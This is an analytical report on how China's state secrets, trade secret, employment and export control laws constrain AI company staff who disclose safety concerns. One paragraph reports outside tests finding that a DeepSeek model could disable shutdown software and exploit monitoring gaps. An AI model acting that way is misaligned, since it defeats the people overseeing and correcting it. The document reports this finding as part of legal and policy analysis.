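# China's state secrets and export control laws and what they leave AI staff who want to report safety concerns

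## Who might report a safety concern, and which laws stand in the way

Staff at Chinese companies that develop large AI models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, learn things about those models that nobody outside the firm knows. A tester may find that a model helps with cyberattacks despite its safeguards. An engineer may learn that management plans to release a model before testing is finished. A safety disclosure is an employee's report of such a danger, in an AI system or in how a firm develops it, to anyone inside or outside the firm.

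China has no law specifically on safety disclosures. Legislators wrote the laws that govern them with spies, smugglers and business rivals in mind, so an employee with a worrying test result has to work out how those laws apply. Employees who report concerns have little legal protection. The law firm CMS, in *Whistleblower protection and reporting channels in China*, finds no general whistleblowing law, no duty on private companies to set up a reporting channel, and no labour-law protection against dismissal for reporting. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HR Internal Investigations 2026*, describe stronger protection in some regulated sectors, such as work safety, food and drugs, and securities, but AI development is not among their examples.

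The staff most likely to have safety concerns to report are those whose job is to look for problems. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing in the AI industry, names safety researchers, evaluators and red-teamers (staff who attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), who raise concerns as a routine part of their work. A memo to a manager is therefore already a safety disclosure, and many concerns presumably go no further.

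### What a disclosure contains and who receives it

The legal risk depends heavily on what the employee passes on. The same concern can take several forms:

- A plain warning with no technical detail, for instance that the firm is about to release a model its own testers think unsafe.
- Test results: what the model did, how often and under what conditions.
- Methods and code, such as the prompts that broke the safeguards, the evaluation software, or the training step that caused the trouble.
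- Model details, meaning the architecture, the training data, the computing power or the trained parameters themselves.
- Records of dealings with officials, such as what the firm told a regulator about a model, or what the regulator asked it to change.

Of the things an employee could disclose, a warning without supporting material carries the least legal risk, but it is also the least useful because the recipient can't check it. Code lets an outsider reproduce the problem, but it is also what the firm and the state have most reason to guard. An employee who wants to be believed therefore has a reason to share riskier material.

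Outsiders can sometimes publish test results without these worries. In October 2026 a Chinese AI-safety group released its findings on DeepSeek's latest model. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the group found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, but the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. An employee might hold very similar results from internal tests, but the firm regards those results as its own.

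AI staff could report a safety concern to four kinds of recipient: their employer, a Chinese authority, the Chinese public, or someone abroad, such as a foreign regulator, journalist or researcher. The last two overlap, since a post on an open website reaches both. Little is publicly known about how employers' own reporting channels work. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, found no public whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud in its *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Alibaba's code of ethics does direct employees to report breaches of law or company policy to a compliance officer, and it promises that they will not face retaliation. Of the five Western developers in the same comparison, only OpenAI had published its policy. Companies that have not published a policy may still have one.

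Five kinds of content and four recipients make twenty combinations. Chinese law bars some of these outright, and some remain lawful. Others are risky mainly because the rules are too vague for anyone to know in advance what they cover. Deciding which disclosures belong in which group depends largely on inference from the legal texts, because no known case has applied them to someone who reported an AI danger.

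### The authorities and the rank of their texts

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) licenses exports and, together with the Ministry of Science and Technology, publishes the list of technologies that firms may not freely send abroad. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection supervises how state bodies and companies classify and guard secrets. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and the AI services that firms offer to the public. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, investigates espionage and leaks to foreign parties.

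Each of these bodies could receive an employee's report, and each could also investigate a leak. The Cyberspace Administration, for example, is a natural place to send a concern about a chatbot. But in September 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the agency was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic, a US developer. The reported targets are companies rather than individual staff.

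The Legislation Law ranks the documents these bodies issue, according to the English text in China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). Laws, which the National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee passes, rank just below the constitution. Administrative regulations, which the State Council (the cabinet) adopts and the premier signs, come next, followed by the rules of individual ministries. Under Article 91, a ministry may not use a rule to reduce people's rights or add to their duties unless a law, or a State Council regulation, decision or order, gives it grounds. Under Article 104, new texts are not retroactive, except for provisions that better protect people's rights. In principle, then, nobody should be held liable under a new rule for a disclosure that was lawful when they made it.

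Ministries also issue announcements and catalogues, and a catalogue takes its force from the law that authorises it. Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, for example, gives MOFCOM and other departments the job of drawing up the lists of prohibited and restricted technologies, so an exporter can breach a national law by sending out something that only a ministry list names. A draft binds nobody until the ministry adopts it. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reported on one such draft, a proposal to add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue, which the two ministries opened for comment in October 2026. Drafts still matter to a cautious employee because they show what officials regard as sensitive.

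### Two export systems

Readers often confuse China's two export control systems, partly because MOFCOM runs both. One rests on the Export Control Law of 2020, which covers military, nuclear and dual-use items. Dual-use items are goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. The other rests on the Foreign Trade Law and covers technology more generally, including technology with no military use. Under this second system, according to the law firm Covington, exporters may not send out prohibited technologies, need a MOFCOM licence for restricted ones, and only have to register the contract for the rest. The technology export catalogue lists the prohibited and restricted technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, counts the catalogue as one of three main control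 lists, beside two for dual-use items. The legislature has revised the Foreign Trade Law with effect from 1 March 2026. Articles 18 to 21 of the new text, translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s National People’s Congress Releases Foreign Trade Law With IP Chapter*, keep the power to prohibit, restrict and license.

Both systems are clearly aimed at companies and their deals. According to Covington, a technology export is a transfer out of mainland China through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. An email from a worried engineer to a foreign researcher, sent without payment, does not look much like any of those. But Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, an earlier guide from another law firm, notes that the definition includes transfers of technical secrets and technical services, and concludes that almost any transfer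 abroad, in any form, has to comply. Lawyers advising companies have good reason to read the rules broadly, so this is weak evidence of how an official would treat the engineer, but it does suggest that the engineer could not safely rely on the narrow reading.

### The confidentiality that binds every employee

The ordinary duty of confidentiality covers far more information than export and secrecy law, and it applies even to people whose work has nothing to do with national security. Article 23 of the Labour Contract Law allows an employment contract to include a promise to keep the firm's trade secrets (China Justice Observer, *Labor Contract Law of China*, 2012, bilingual text). Under rules that the State Administration for Market Regulation (the market regulator) brought into force on 1 June 2026, an employee without such a clause can still owe this duty because of company policies, the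 firm's security measures, or good faith and trade practice (国家市场监督管理总局, *商业秘密保护规定*, 2026, official Chinese text; China IP Law Update, *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations*, 2026, English translation).

Article 25 of the Labour Contract Law lets employment contracts set penalties in only two situations, usually read as leaving early after training the firm paid for and breaking a non-compete clause (a promise not to work for a rival for up to two years after leaving). A contract therefore cannot set a fixed penalty for a leak. The employer can still claim compensation for its losses, and according to the legal publisher Chambers it can also set non-defamation rules and claim compensation for breaches. Article 39 lets it dismiss anyone who seriously violates company rules. For most staff, dismissal is probably the most likely consequence of an unauthorised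 disclosure.

Article 32 of the same law helps the employee a little, by giving workers the right to criticise, report and accuse their employer over working conditions that endanger their life or health. That would cover a technician who works beside faulty wiring in a data centre, but not, on any ordinary reading, an employee worried that a model could help strangers attack a power grid, because the model is not a working condition.

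Trade secret law goes further than the contract, because it carries fines and can apply to people who never signed anything. Article 10 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force in its current form since 15 October 2025, defines a trade secret as commercial information that the public does not know, that has commercial value, and that its holder has taken measures to keep confidential. China IP Law Update's *China’s National People’s Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) provides the definition in English. The 2026 rules list algorithms, data, computer programs and code as examples of technical information. Signed confidentiality agreements, restricted access and activity logs all count as measures, so a competently run AI lab will nearly always meet the last condition.

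A safety finding must have commercial value to count as a trade secret. Under Article 7 of the rules, even failed experimental data can meet this test if it could bring the holder some benefit, such as shorter research time or a better product reputation. The record of a failed safety test could well qualify, since a rival could learn from it. A firm might even argue that keeping the result secret is valuable because disclosure would hurt the product's reputation. The rules do not address this argument, and it is unclear whether the market regulator would accept it. A plain warning contains much less that could qualify, but "business information" includes plans and management, so a warning that mentions an unannounced release date may still reveal a trade secret.

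The definition excludes information that is already public, and Article 15 generally allows people to extract technical information from a product they obtained through public channels. Outside testers therefore face relatively little legal risk, particularly with models whose trained parameters the developer has published. An employee could in theory demonstrate the same safety problem by testing only the public version, but the firm's own rules on what staff may publish would still apply.

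An individual who infringes a trade secret faces a fine of RMB 100,000 to 1 million, or up to RMB 5 million in serious cases. Under Article 26 of the rules, serious cases include those that harm the national or public interest. Article 10 of the law also covers third parties, potentially including journalists, who knew or should have known that an employee was breaking the duty and used or published the information anyway. The recipient's location matters too, because the Criminal Law has a separate crime, distinct from infringing trade secrets, of stealing, spying out, buying or illegally supplying them for parties abroad, according to 李 (2026), *“看不见的资产”如何守护*, a Chinese law firm's note on protecting "invisible assets".

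The most important exception for safety disclosures is Article 15(iv) of the 2026 rules. Disclosing a trade secret to state organs or bodies with statutory administrative functions generally does not count as infringement if the person acts in accordance with the law and out of a need to expose illegal acts, safeguard national security or protect the public interest. CMS's *China Released Provisions on the Protection of Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises this as disclosure to safeguard the public interest, which is looser than the text. The exception does not cover disclosure to a newspaper, on social media or to a foreign safety institute, however strong the public interest.

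The defence has gaps even for reports to the authorities. It appears in a ministry's rules, and Article 10 of the law itself has no equivalent, although CMS notes that judicial interpretations and leading cases already supported defences of this kind. It also protects disclosure, which is a separate act from gathering the evidence. Under Article 10(iv) of the rules, sending trade secrets without authorisation to an email account or cloud drive outside the firm's control is an improper way of obtaining them. An employee who forwards the test logs to a private account and then reports to a regulator may have a defence only for the report.

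All of this applies only if the information is merely commercial. Under Article 28 of the rules, information that is also a state secret falls under the State Secrets Law, which the legislature revised in 2024. Under that law, the employer's consent does not settle what an employee may pass on.

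## The State Secrets Law as revised in 2024

Article 5 of the State Secrets Law requires every organisation and citizen to guard state secrets, regardless of their contracts. China first passed the law in 1988. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress revised it in 2010 and again on 27 February 2024, and the current text took effect on 1 May 2024.

The 2024 revision left the definition of a state secret unchanged, according to NPC Observer, a website that tracks the Chinese legislature, which compared the 2010 law, an October 2023 draft and the final text. Under Article 2, a state secret is a matter that bears on national security and interests, has been classified through the legal procedure, and may be known only to a limited group of people for a limited time. A matter must meet all of these conditions, so on the plain wording, an alarming test result that nobody has classified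 through that procedure is not a state secret, however sensitive it is. Several other provisions weaken that conclusion.

### What officials may classify, and at what level

Article 13 lists seven areas that state secrets can come from. In the English translation of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), these are major policy decisions, defence and the armed forces, diplomacy, economic and social development, science and technology, state security work and criminal investigations, and anything else that the National Administration of State Secrets Protection (the secrecy administration) adds. A matter in one of these areas is a state secret only if leaking it could harm national security or interests. Science and technology is the most obviously relevant area for AI staff, though records of a firm's dealings with the police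 or the intelligence service might fall under state security work.

The article gives little guidance, since the entry for science and technology covers "secrets concerning science and technology" and leaves open which those are. The levels are clearer:

| Level | Harm from a leak | Longest normal term | Who may classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (绝密) | Extremely serious | 30 years | Central and provincial state bodies, and organisations they authorise |
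| Secret (机密) | Serious | 20 years | The same, plus city-level bodies and organisations they authorise |
| Confidential (秘密) | Some harm | 10 years | The same as for secret |

A secret lapses when its term runs out, unless the body that classified it extends the term beforehand. Some official lists set an indefinite term.

To classify a matter, the employee handling it proposes a level, a term and who may know about it, and a classification officer (the head of the organisation or someone the head appoints) approves the proposal. The secrecy administration's rules on classification, *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), in force since 1 May 2025, require a written record that names the employee and the officer and gives the basis for the decision. The organisation must then mark the document with its level and term or, where it can't, notify those allowed to know in writing. So an employee who handles state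 secrets should normally know that they are secret.

A private AI company has no power of its own to classify information, but it can request that power. Under the 2025 rules, a state body may authorise an organisation that often produces secrets, defined as an average of at least six a year over the past three years. Each authorisation usually lasts up to five years. Article 17 of the revised law added a fallback that lets the national or a provincial secrecy administration grant the power directly in special circumstances.

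WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, a client note from a US law firm, calls this addition particularly problematic because it makes it harder to know what counts as a secret. Its example of special circumstances is a decision that cannot wait for higher authorities. The 2025 rules, issued after the note, instead list applicants with no superior body or no clear supervising department and applications that span several industries, plus a catch-all. A private AI developer with no parent ministry fits this description rather well, so WilmerHale's concern has some basis for this report's purposes, though not for the reason the firm gave.

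### The lists of classified matters

Most of the detail about what counts as a state secret is in lists. The State Council's implementing regulation, *保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), in force since 1 September 2024, sets out how these lists work. The secrecy administration, alone or with the central body responsible for a field, issues a scope list for that field. Each entry must give the matter's name, its secrecy level and term, who may know it, and the tier of organisation that produces it. Every body with the power to classify then uses the scope lists to write its own table of secret matters, which it files with the secrecy administration and must keep up to date. Officials who classify matters must also receive special training, the South China Morning Post reported.

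The public cannot read all of these lists. Article 15 of the law requires publication only "within the relevant scope", and under the 2025 rules a list can itself be a state secret. The mapping list, which the natural resources ministry and the secrecy administration issued in 2020, is partly public, but entries 1 and 4 contain only the word "omitted". It classifies the algorithms and parameters of the state-approved technology for protecting sensitive geographic data at the middle level of secrecy, for an indefinite term. The rules issued with the list allow information to be classified at the lowest level if leaking it would damage the country's core technical standing in mapping.

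Officials have already classified algorithms and parameters in one civilian field and accepted a lead in technology as a reason for secrecy. A secrets list for advanced AI could take the same form. An engineer without permission to see the list might be unable to read the entry that covers their own work.

When a matter meets the harm test but appears on no list, Article 25 of the implementing regulation requires the organisation to give it a provisional level, protect it at that level and report it within ten working days. The national secrecy administration decides top secret cases and those from central bodies, and its provincial counterparts decide the rest, each within ten working days. If organisations disagree about an already classified matter, they must protect it at the highest level any of them claims until they have a ruling. Only organisations can use these procedures, so an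 engineer who doubts that a document is really secret has to persuade the employer to ask for a ruling.

### How a private AI company comes to hold state secrets

Many of the law's duties fall on "organs and units", which Article 7 defines as state organs and units that involve state secrets. WilmerHale reads Article 8, which requires a secrecy office or officer, as applying to all organisations, whether or not they are likely to see a secret. The Chinese text doesn't support this reading, because Article 8 uses the phrase defined in Article 7. *Message From The Revisions To The Law On Guarding State Secrets* (2024), by the Chinese law firm Global Law Office, says the law clearly separates entities that hold state secrets from those that do not, and gives each different obligations. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* concludes that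 the changes mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to secrets. Henan province's secrecy measures, in force since February 2026, use the same definition as Article 7.

A private developer crosses that line once it handles secrets, most obviously by selling to the state. Companies that do weapons research, integrate classified computer systems or do certain other secret work need a secrecy licence under Article 41. The implementing regulation requires companies doing secret work, among other things, to have been incorporated in China for at least a year, to have had no leak in the past year, and to staff the work with Chinese nationals, unless the state provides otherwise. The customer must sign a secrecy agreement with the company, and Article 49 of the regulation mentions agreements with individuals too. An evaluator who tests a model for the military would probably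 have signed an agreement that makes their duty of secrecy clear.

Under Article 18 of the law, an organisation that produces material from someone else's secret must classify that material at the matching level, which lawyers call derived classification. The 2025 rules let it do this without classification authority of its own. The implementing regulation applies derived classification when new material repeats the original, touches on its marked secret points, or summarises, compiles or fills in its content, or when the original classifier has expressly asked for it.

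If a ministry gives a developer a classified specification and the developer writes a test report that restates parts of it, that report is a state secret from the start. But the 2025 rules also provide that organisations should not apply derived classification to material that does not summarise, compile or elaborate the secret content. If the same developer finds in ordinary testing that its general model helps with cyberattacks, having a ministry as a customer does not by itself make that finding secret.

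Data that is not secret on its own can become a state secret when it is combined or linked. Article 36, which is new, requires organs and units to protect such data. If a combined dataset is precise or large enough to meet the harm test but no list covers it, the organisation must protect it and ask the responsible central body to decide. AI developers combine data on a very large scale, so a disclosure that describes a training set could raise this problem even if every source in it was harmless.

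The company's own research is the least certain case. In 2015 the science ministry and the secrecy administration issued rules on secrets in science and technology (*科学技术保密规定*). The rules call for classification where a leak could weaken defence or policing, lower China's international competitiveness in science and technology, hold back long-term development, or harm the country's reputation, interests or foreign relations. The core content to protect includes key know-how, parameters and processes. An organisation without the power to classify must first protect the material, then apply to its superior or supervising body, or to the provincial science department if it has neither.

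Read literally, the competitiveness test would cover the training method of a leading unreleased model. A safety finding fits less naturally, although an official could argue that news of a dangerous Chinese model harms the country's reputation.

The rules also limit what organisations can classify. The 2015 rules exclude anything already public in China or abroad, which covers the published parameters of open models. The 2025 rules bar organisations from classifying trade secrets. That seems to conflict with the market regulator's 2026 rules, which assume that some trade secrets are also state secrets. The most likely reading is that commercial value alone can't justify classification, but a method whose leak would harm national security can still qualify. No publicly known case has tested this reading on an AI model.

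Global Law Office calls the 2024 revisions "relatively insubstantial". Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* (2024) finds the definition broad and vague but expects no substantial effect on the ordinary business of most multinationals. In *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* (2024), a Chinese policy analyst who writes as Geotechnopolit argues that most edits update the law for new technology or clarify its wording. The comparison chart largely supports these assessments.

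But they were all writing about foreign businesses, which mostly work outside areas involving state secrets because of China's investment screening, as Global Law Office notes. A Chinese AI developer can take the government and defence contracts that foreign firms don't get, and Baker McKenzie expects state secrets to matter more in high technology. The older parts of the law are already demanding for such a developer's staff, so the modesty of the revision is little comfort to them.

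### Secret-related personnel

The heaviest duties fall on secret-related personnel, people whose posts give them access to state secrets. Article 43 sorts them into core, important and general grades. The employer identifies the posts and vets each candidate, and the employee completes training and signs a secrecy pledge. The employer must also record everyone who learns of a secret classified at the middle level or above, so anyone investigating a leak would start with a short list of people.

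Secret-related personnel need approval before they go abroad. Article 45 forbids approval if the authorities believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major loss to national interests. Under Article 52 of the implementing regulation, the employer's personnel department and secrecy office give their opinion first, and the traveller must report on relevant matters while abroad. The 2010 law already required travel approval, although WilmerHale writes that these people "are now required" to obtain it.

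The 2024 revision added to the rules for people who leave secret-related posts. They enter a restriction period (脱密期), during which the 2010 law already limited which jobs they could take. Article 46 now also forbids them to leave the country in breach of the rules during that period. The law does not fix the period's length, which according to Geotechnopolit usually depends on the classification level and the nature of the post. Before leaving the post, employees have an exit interview, sign another pledge, and give up secret documents, devices and system access. They must still keep the secrets after the period ends. The revised law also entitles people whose rights suffer for secrecy reasons to benefits or compensation.

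The 2015 science rules also require secret-related staff to go through a secrecy review before they publish a paper, apply for a patent or take part in an academic exchange, and to notify their employer's secrecy office before international scientific cooperation. A safety researcher in this group therefore cannot lawfully present a finding at a conference without a prior review.

Most employees of a consumer AI company are presumably not secret-related personnel, because that status applies to people in particular posts, who are vetted and sign a pledge. Someone who has never signed one can be fairly confident that the status doesn't apply to them. If a state secret reaches them by accident, they still have the general duty in Article 5 to keep it secret, and Article 47 would require them to take remedial steps and report the leak.

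### Network operators and investigations

If an employee posts a safety concern on a Chinese platform, the platform may also have to block and report the post. Article 34 requires network operators to manage what their users publish and help the authorities investigate suspected leaks. An operator that suspects a post leaks a state secret must immediately stop transmitting it, keep the records and report it. The operator must also delete the content if the secrecy administration, the police or the state security authorities ask.

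China Daily's *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks* (2024) reports the secrecy administration's explanation that these provisions were strengthened because digital technology has made secrets harder to manage. The 2010 law required operators to act on posts that involved a leak, and the 2024 law extends this to suspected leaks.

The implementing regulation adds fines of RMB 50,000 to 500,000 for operators, and RMB 10,000 to 100,000 for the people responsible, in serious cases where an operator fails to take remedial measures after a leak or refuses to help an investigation. It sets no penalty for removing too much. A moderator can't easily tell whether an engineer's post about an unreleased model contains a state secret, so the safer choice for the operator is to take it down, keep the account data and report it. An AI company that runs a public chatbot is very likely a network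 operator too, so it would have to help investigators looking into its own staff.

Article 52 of the law allows investigators from the secrecy administration to read files, question people, and register and hold devices. Baker McKenzie describes this as an expansion of their powers, but Geotechnopolit points out that a 2014 regulation already gave them these powers and that the legislature only wrote them into the law.

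### Whether a safety finding can be a state secret

An evaluator at a private developer might find that an unreleased model can plan an attack on a power grid. If the work was unrelated to any state contract and nobody has marked the result as secret, there is a strong case for treating it as an ordinary company matter. Article 2 makes procedure part of the definition of a state secret, and under the 2025 rules, officials should classify as little and as precisely as possible.

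The rules on openness also limit what can be classified. Article 4 of the law requires disclosure of matters that laws and administrative regulations require to be public, and Article 5 of the implementing regulation bars organs and units from classifying them. The 2025 rules also exclude matters that the public needs to know widely, which could include a danger to the power grid. But these provisions bind the officials who classify, and none authorises an employee to publish. To rely on Article 4, the evaluator would also need a law or State Council regulation that requires the publication of AI test results, and the State Secrets Law itself contains no such requirement.

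The evaluator is most vulnerable at appraisal. When investigators handle a suspected leak, Article 53 lets them ask the national or a provincial secrecy administration whether the material is a state secret and at what level. The appraisers apply secrecy law and the scope lists, and normally have 30 days. Neither the law nor the implementing regulation limits appraisal to documents that were already marked as secret. If a scope list covered the finding, the appraisers might conclude that the company should have classified it, and treat it as a state secret despite the missing mark.

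A lawyer could argue that an unmarked document doesn't meet the definition because nobody completed the procedure, and on the text this seems the better argument. But the secrecy administration makes the appraisal, and it has an interest in the broader view. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* (2024) describes most of the revisions as modernisation, yet reports that lawyers reviewing documents for transfer abroad err on the side of caution because officials might designate information as secret retroactively. It cites no example, but it shows that practitioners take the risk seriously, which is some evidence that the risk is real, though much weaker than a decided case.

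Officials can also classify a finding before it gets out. The implementing regulation calls for classification when a secret first arises, but the secrecy administration can have a mistaken decision corrected, and under the 2025 rules a superior or supervising body can classify a subordinate's material directly. An employee who raises a concern internally might therefore prompt management to ask for classification. Once the employee has notice of the decision, passing the finding on would disclose a state secret and could bring criminal liability. This scenario is inferred, not observed, and a firm that wants to sell its model has reasons not to involve the secrecy administration. Over-classification is also a breach, but the people responsible face little more than criticism unless the consequences are serious.

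The 2025 rules forbid classifying anything that is already lawfully public or whose circulation nobody can control, so results that outside testers have published should be safe to discuss. Information sent to a single foreign researcher is harder to judge, because officials might believe they can still contain it.

If a finding is a state secret, the employee's reasons for disclosing it are no defence. The State Secrets Law has no public-interest exception and, WilmerHale notes, none for dissent or protest. Even a report to a regulator can count as a leak. The secrecy administration's rules on leak cases, *泄密案件查处办法*, in force since 2018, define a leak as any breach of secrecy law that lets a secret reach someone who should not know it. They also treat sending a secret over the internet without approved protection as a leak. Under Article 21 of the law, the organisation's head or a person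 the head names must approve anyone outside the permitted circle who needs to know a secret for work. An official at the internet regulator would ordinarily be outside that circle. The State Secrets Law has no equivalent of the trade secret exception for reports to state bodies, although it is hard to say how severely officials would treat an engineer who sent a classified warning to the right ministry.

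The existing protection covers people who report breaches of secrecy. Under the implementing regulation, the secrecy administration must accept such reports from citizens and protect the lawful rights of those who make them, and the state rewards people who promptly report leaks. These provisions fit a colleague who reports the evaluator better than they fit the evaluator. But wrongful classification also violates the law, so an employee who believes that someone classified a safety result to bury it could report the classification to the secrecy administration. That body has the authority to decide whether the result is secret, but no particular responsibility for whether the model is dangerous.

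## Work secrets

The State Secrets Law also protects work secrets (工作秘密), which are not state secrets. Article 64 defines them as matters that organs and units produce or obtain while performing their functions and that would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. It requires organs and units to take the necessary protective measures and leaves the details to separate rules.

The article doesn't say who decides that something is a work secret, whether the document must be marked as one, or what happens to a person who leaks it. This matters to AI staff because developers and regulators exchange unclassified papers that neither side wants published, and a safety disclosure might well quote them.

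### Where the category comes from

The 2010 law did not mention work secrets. The comparison chart in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* shows that the October 2023 draft introduced them with a narrower definition than the one that passed. Under the draft, organs and units had to designate a matter as a work secret if leaking it would hinder their normal work or harm national security or the public interest. The final text replaced these tests with "certain adverse effects" and dropped the requirement to designate work secrets. Under the final wording, information that would merely embarrass an agency might qualify.

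Officials had used the term for years before that. Geotechnopolit traces it to the Civil Servant Law of 2005, which required civil servants to keep state secrets and work secrets (Article 12) and forbade them to disclose either (Article 53). Training questions on the website of Qinghai province's civil affairs department, apparently from 2013, cover the difference between the two. So Article 64 put an existing administrative practice into the State Secrets Law. Geotechnopolit compares the term to "controlled unclassified information", the US government's label for sensitive information that isn't classified.

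### The rules that have followed

Article 73 of the State Council's implementing regulation adds a little detail on work secrets. The regulation has 74 articles, according to Xinhua's *China unveils rules for implementing law on guarding state secrets* (2024). Each central state body must list the work secrets in its field and file the list with the secrecy administration. Organs and units must protect their work secrets by technical means and monitor their own compliance. The regulation does not require anyone to publish the lists.

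As of late 2026, neither the separate measure that Article 64 calls for nor any ministry's list appears to be public. Officials may already have internal versions. Henan province's secrecy measures require organs and units to protect work secrets according to "relevant state provisions" but don't name those provisions. The phrase could refer to an unpublished document or leave room for a future one.

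Henan has its own rule for declassified state secrets. If such a secret still meets the conditions for a work secret, the organisation must designate it as one, and nobody may publish it without the consent of the body that originally classified it. If a Henan agency classified an assessment of an AI system in the power grid, for example, the assessment might stay confidential after its secrecy term expired. None of the developers named earlier is based in Henan, but other provinces could adopt the same rule.

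### Whether Article 64 binds companies

Geotechnopolit reads Article 64 as a rule for government staff that does not extend to businesses or the general public, though it concedes that the term has created some ambiguity. Dang's South China Morning Post report, *China rolls out strict new measures for government sector*, also presents the implementing regulation as controls on officials. Winston & Strawn stresses that the law does not clearly define work secrets and says companies may need to adjust the checks they run before sending information abroad, though it expects the overall procedure to stay the same. Baker McKenzie takes a middle position, placing the duty on government agencies and entities with access to state secrets.

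Baker McKenzie's reading fits the text best. Article 64 uses the phrase that Article 7 defines, and the 2025 classification rules repeat that definition, so a developer that handles no state secrets has no duty under Article 64, even though "unit" (单位) means any workplace in everyday Chinese. A private company with a classified defence contract does count as a unit, so Geotechnopolit's reading is slightly too narrow.

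Even that company might argue that Article 64 doesn't apply because it was carrying out a contract. The article covers what organs and units produce or obtain while performing their "functions" (职能), a word that Chinese officials normally use for the tasks of a public body. No known ruling has settled the point.

Article 5's general duty of secrecy doesn't fill the gap either. The 2010 version required every citizen to "guard state secrets", while the 2024 Chinese text says only that every citizen has a duty of "保密" (keeping secrets). The duty is still limited to state secrets, because Article 3 introduces 保密 as an abbreviation for guarding them.

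The strongest evidence for the narrower reading is the Anti-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, which requires every citizen and organisation to keep any counter-espionage work secrets they know. (Geotechnopolit wrongly quotes this provision as Article 8 of the State Secrets Law.) Legislators could clearly write a work-secret duty for everyone, but a year later, in Article 64, they wrote one for organs and units.

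The Anti-Espionage Law's duty to keep counter-espionage work secrets applies to AI staff personally, wherever they work. If state security officers question an engineer about a suspected leak to a foreign company, their questions could be work secrets of this kind. Mentioning the interview in a later safety disclosure could therefore breach that duty, even if the disclosure is otherwise harmless.

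The promised measure could still widen the category. The Legislation Law should stop a ministry from doing so, because Article 64 gives grounds only for duties on organs and units. But the article doesn't specify who will write the measure, and the State Council has more freedom than a ministry. Geotechnopolit urges the drafters not to extend the duty to ordinary citizens and businesses, so even a defender of the law seems to think this is possible.

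### What staff at a private developer might hold

Letters from regulators are the most likely case. Suppose the Cyberspace Administration writes to a developer asking it to delay a model because of poor test results. The agency produced the letter while performing its functions, so it could reasonably treat the letter as a work secret and would have to protect it. The developer has no such duty under Article 64, unless it is a unit that involves state secrets. The agency must also protect its copy of the developer's reply, which it has "obtained", but that duty doesn't stop the developer from publishing the reply.

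The agency can get much the same result by agreement. An obvious protective measure is to ask a company to promise confidentiality before it sees a document. An engineer who then leaks the document breaks the company's promise and probably its internal rules, so they could lose their job even though Article 64 doesn't apply to them.

An unpublished security assessment usually mixes the company's information with the state's. The test results belong to the developer and are probably trade secrets. A regulator's comments on those results are more likely to be work secrets. Digital Watch's *China tightens controls on technology leaks with updated secrecy laws* (2026) calls the market regulator's trade secret rules "secrecy laws", which makes them easy to confuse with the state's own secrecy rules, but they apply whether or not the state has any interest in the information.

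An employee who says that a model helped with cyberattacks in testing discloses company information. Adding that the regulator knew and let the release go ahead also discloses the agency's information, and is likely to embarrass officials far more. The public may most need to hear this second part, since it means the normal check has failed, but Article 64 has no public-interest exception for it.

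Draft rules raise a similar problem. Anyone may discuss a draft that a ministry has opened for public comment, as the commerce and science ministries did with the technology export catalogue in October 2026. But if a ministry sends an early draft to only a few companies, it may well regard the text as a work secret until publication. An engineer who thinks the draft is too weak can describe the danger it overlooks without quoting it. Quoting it could also get the official who shared it into trouble, because that official has a personal duty of secrecy under the Civil Servant Law and the ministry might well start its search for the leak with them.

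Joint projects with state laboratories are the hardest to assess in advance. If the laboratory handles state secrets, Article 64 requires it to protect any sensitive results it produces, including those from joint work. The company's staff may not know this unless the project agreement mentions it. If the laboratory gives the company classified material, the company also becomes a unit that involves state secrets, with its own duty to protect work secrets.

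When an employee reports a concern to an authority, the report is a matter that the agency "obtains" while performing its functions, so an official who revealed the employee's name could be leaking a work secret. Nobody is known to have relied on this argument. The duty to protect work secrets also gives officials a reason not to tell the employee what the agency did next.

### Staff at state-backed institutes

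Article 64 always binds state organs, but it binds state-funded research institutes and state-owned companies only if their work involves state secrets. Many public institutes do some classified research, and research is clearly one of their functions, so Article 64 will cover them more often and more clearly than private developers.

Institutes can also impose duties through their own rules. Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics adopted secrecy rules in 2014 that control papers and other materials containing state secrets or work secrets. Northwest A&F University's undated secrecy rules use the label "internal matters" for anything that is not a state secret but is "not suitable" for release for a certain time. That definition does not require that release would cause harm. Neither university is an AI laboratory, but their rules show that a public institution can restrict unclassified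 research without a national measure.

A researcher at a state-backed AI institute should read the institute's secrecy rules before sharing an unpublished finding, even one from an unclassified project. A professor who works part-time for a private developer should also read their university's rules, which may cover results from shared work. Someone employed only by the developer would normally check their contract, the company's policies and trade secret law.

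### Consequences of a leak

The implementing regulation sets one penalty for leaks of work secrets, which is disciplinary sanctions (处分). These are workplace punishments for officials and other public-sector staff, such as a demerit, demotion or dismissal. Under Article 73, the managers and other people directly responsible face them when a breach of the relevant provisions causes a leak and the circumstances are serious. The article sets no fine and doesn't mention prosecution.

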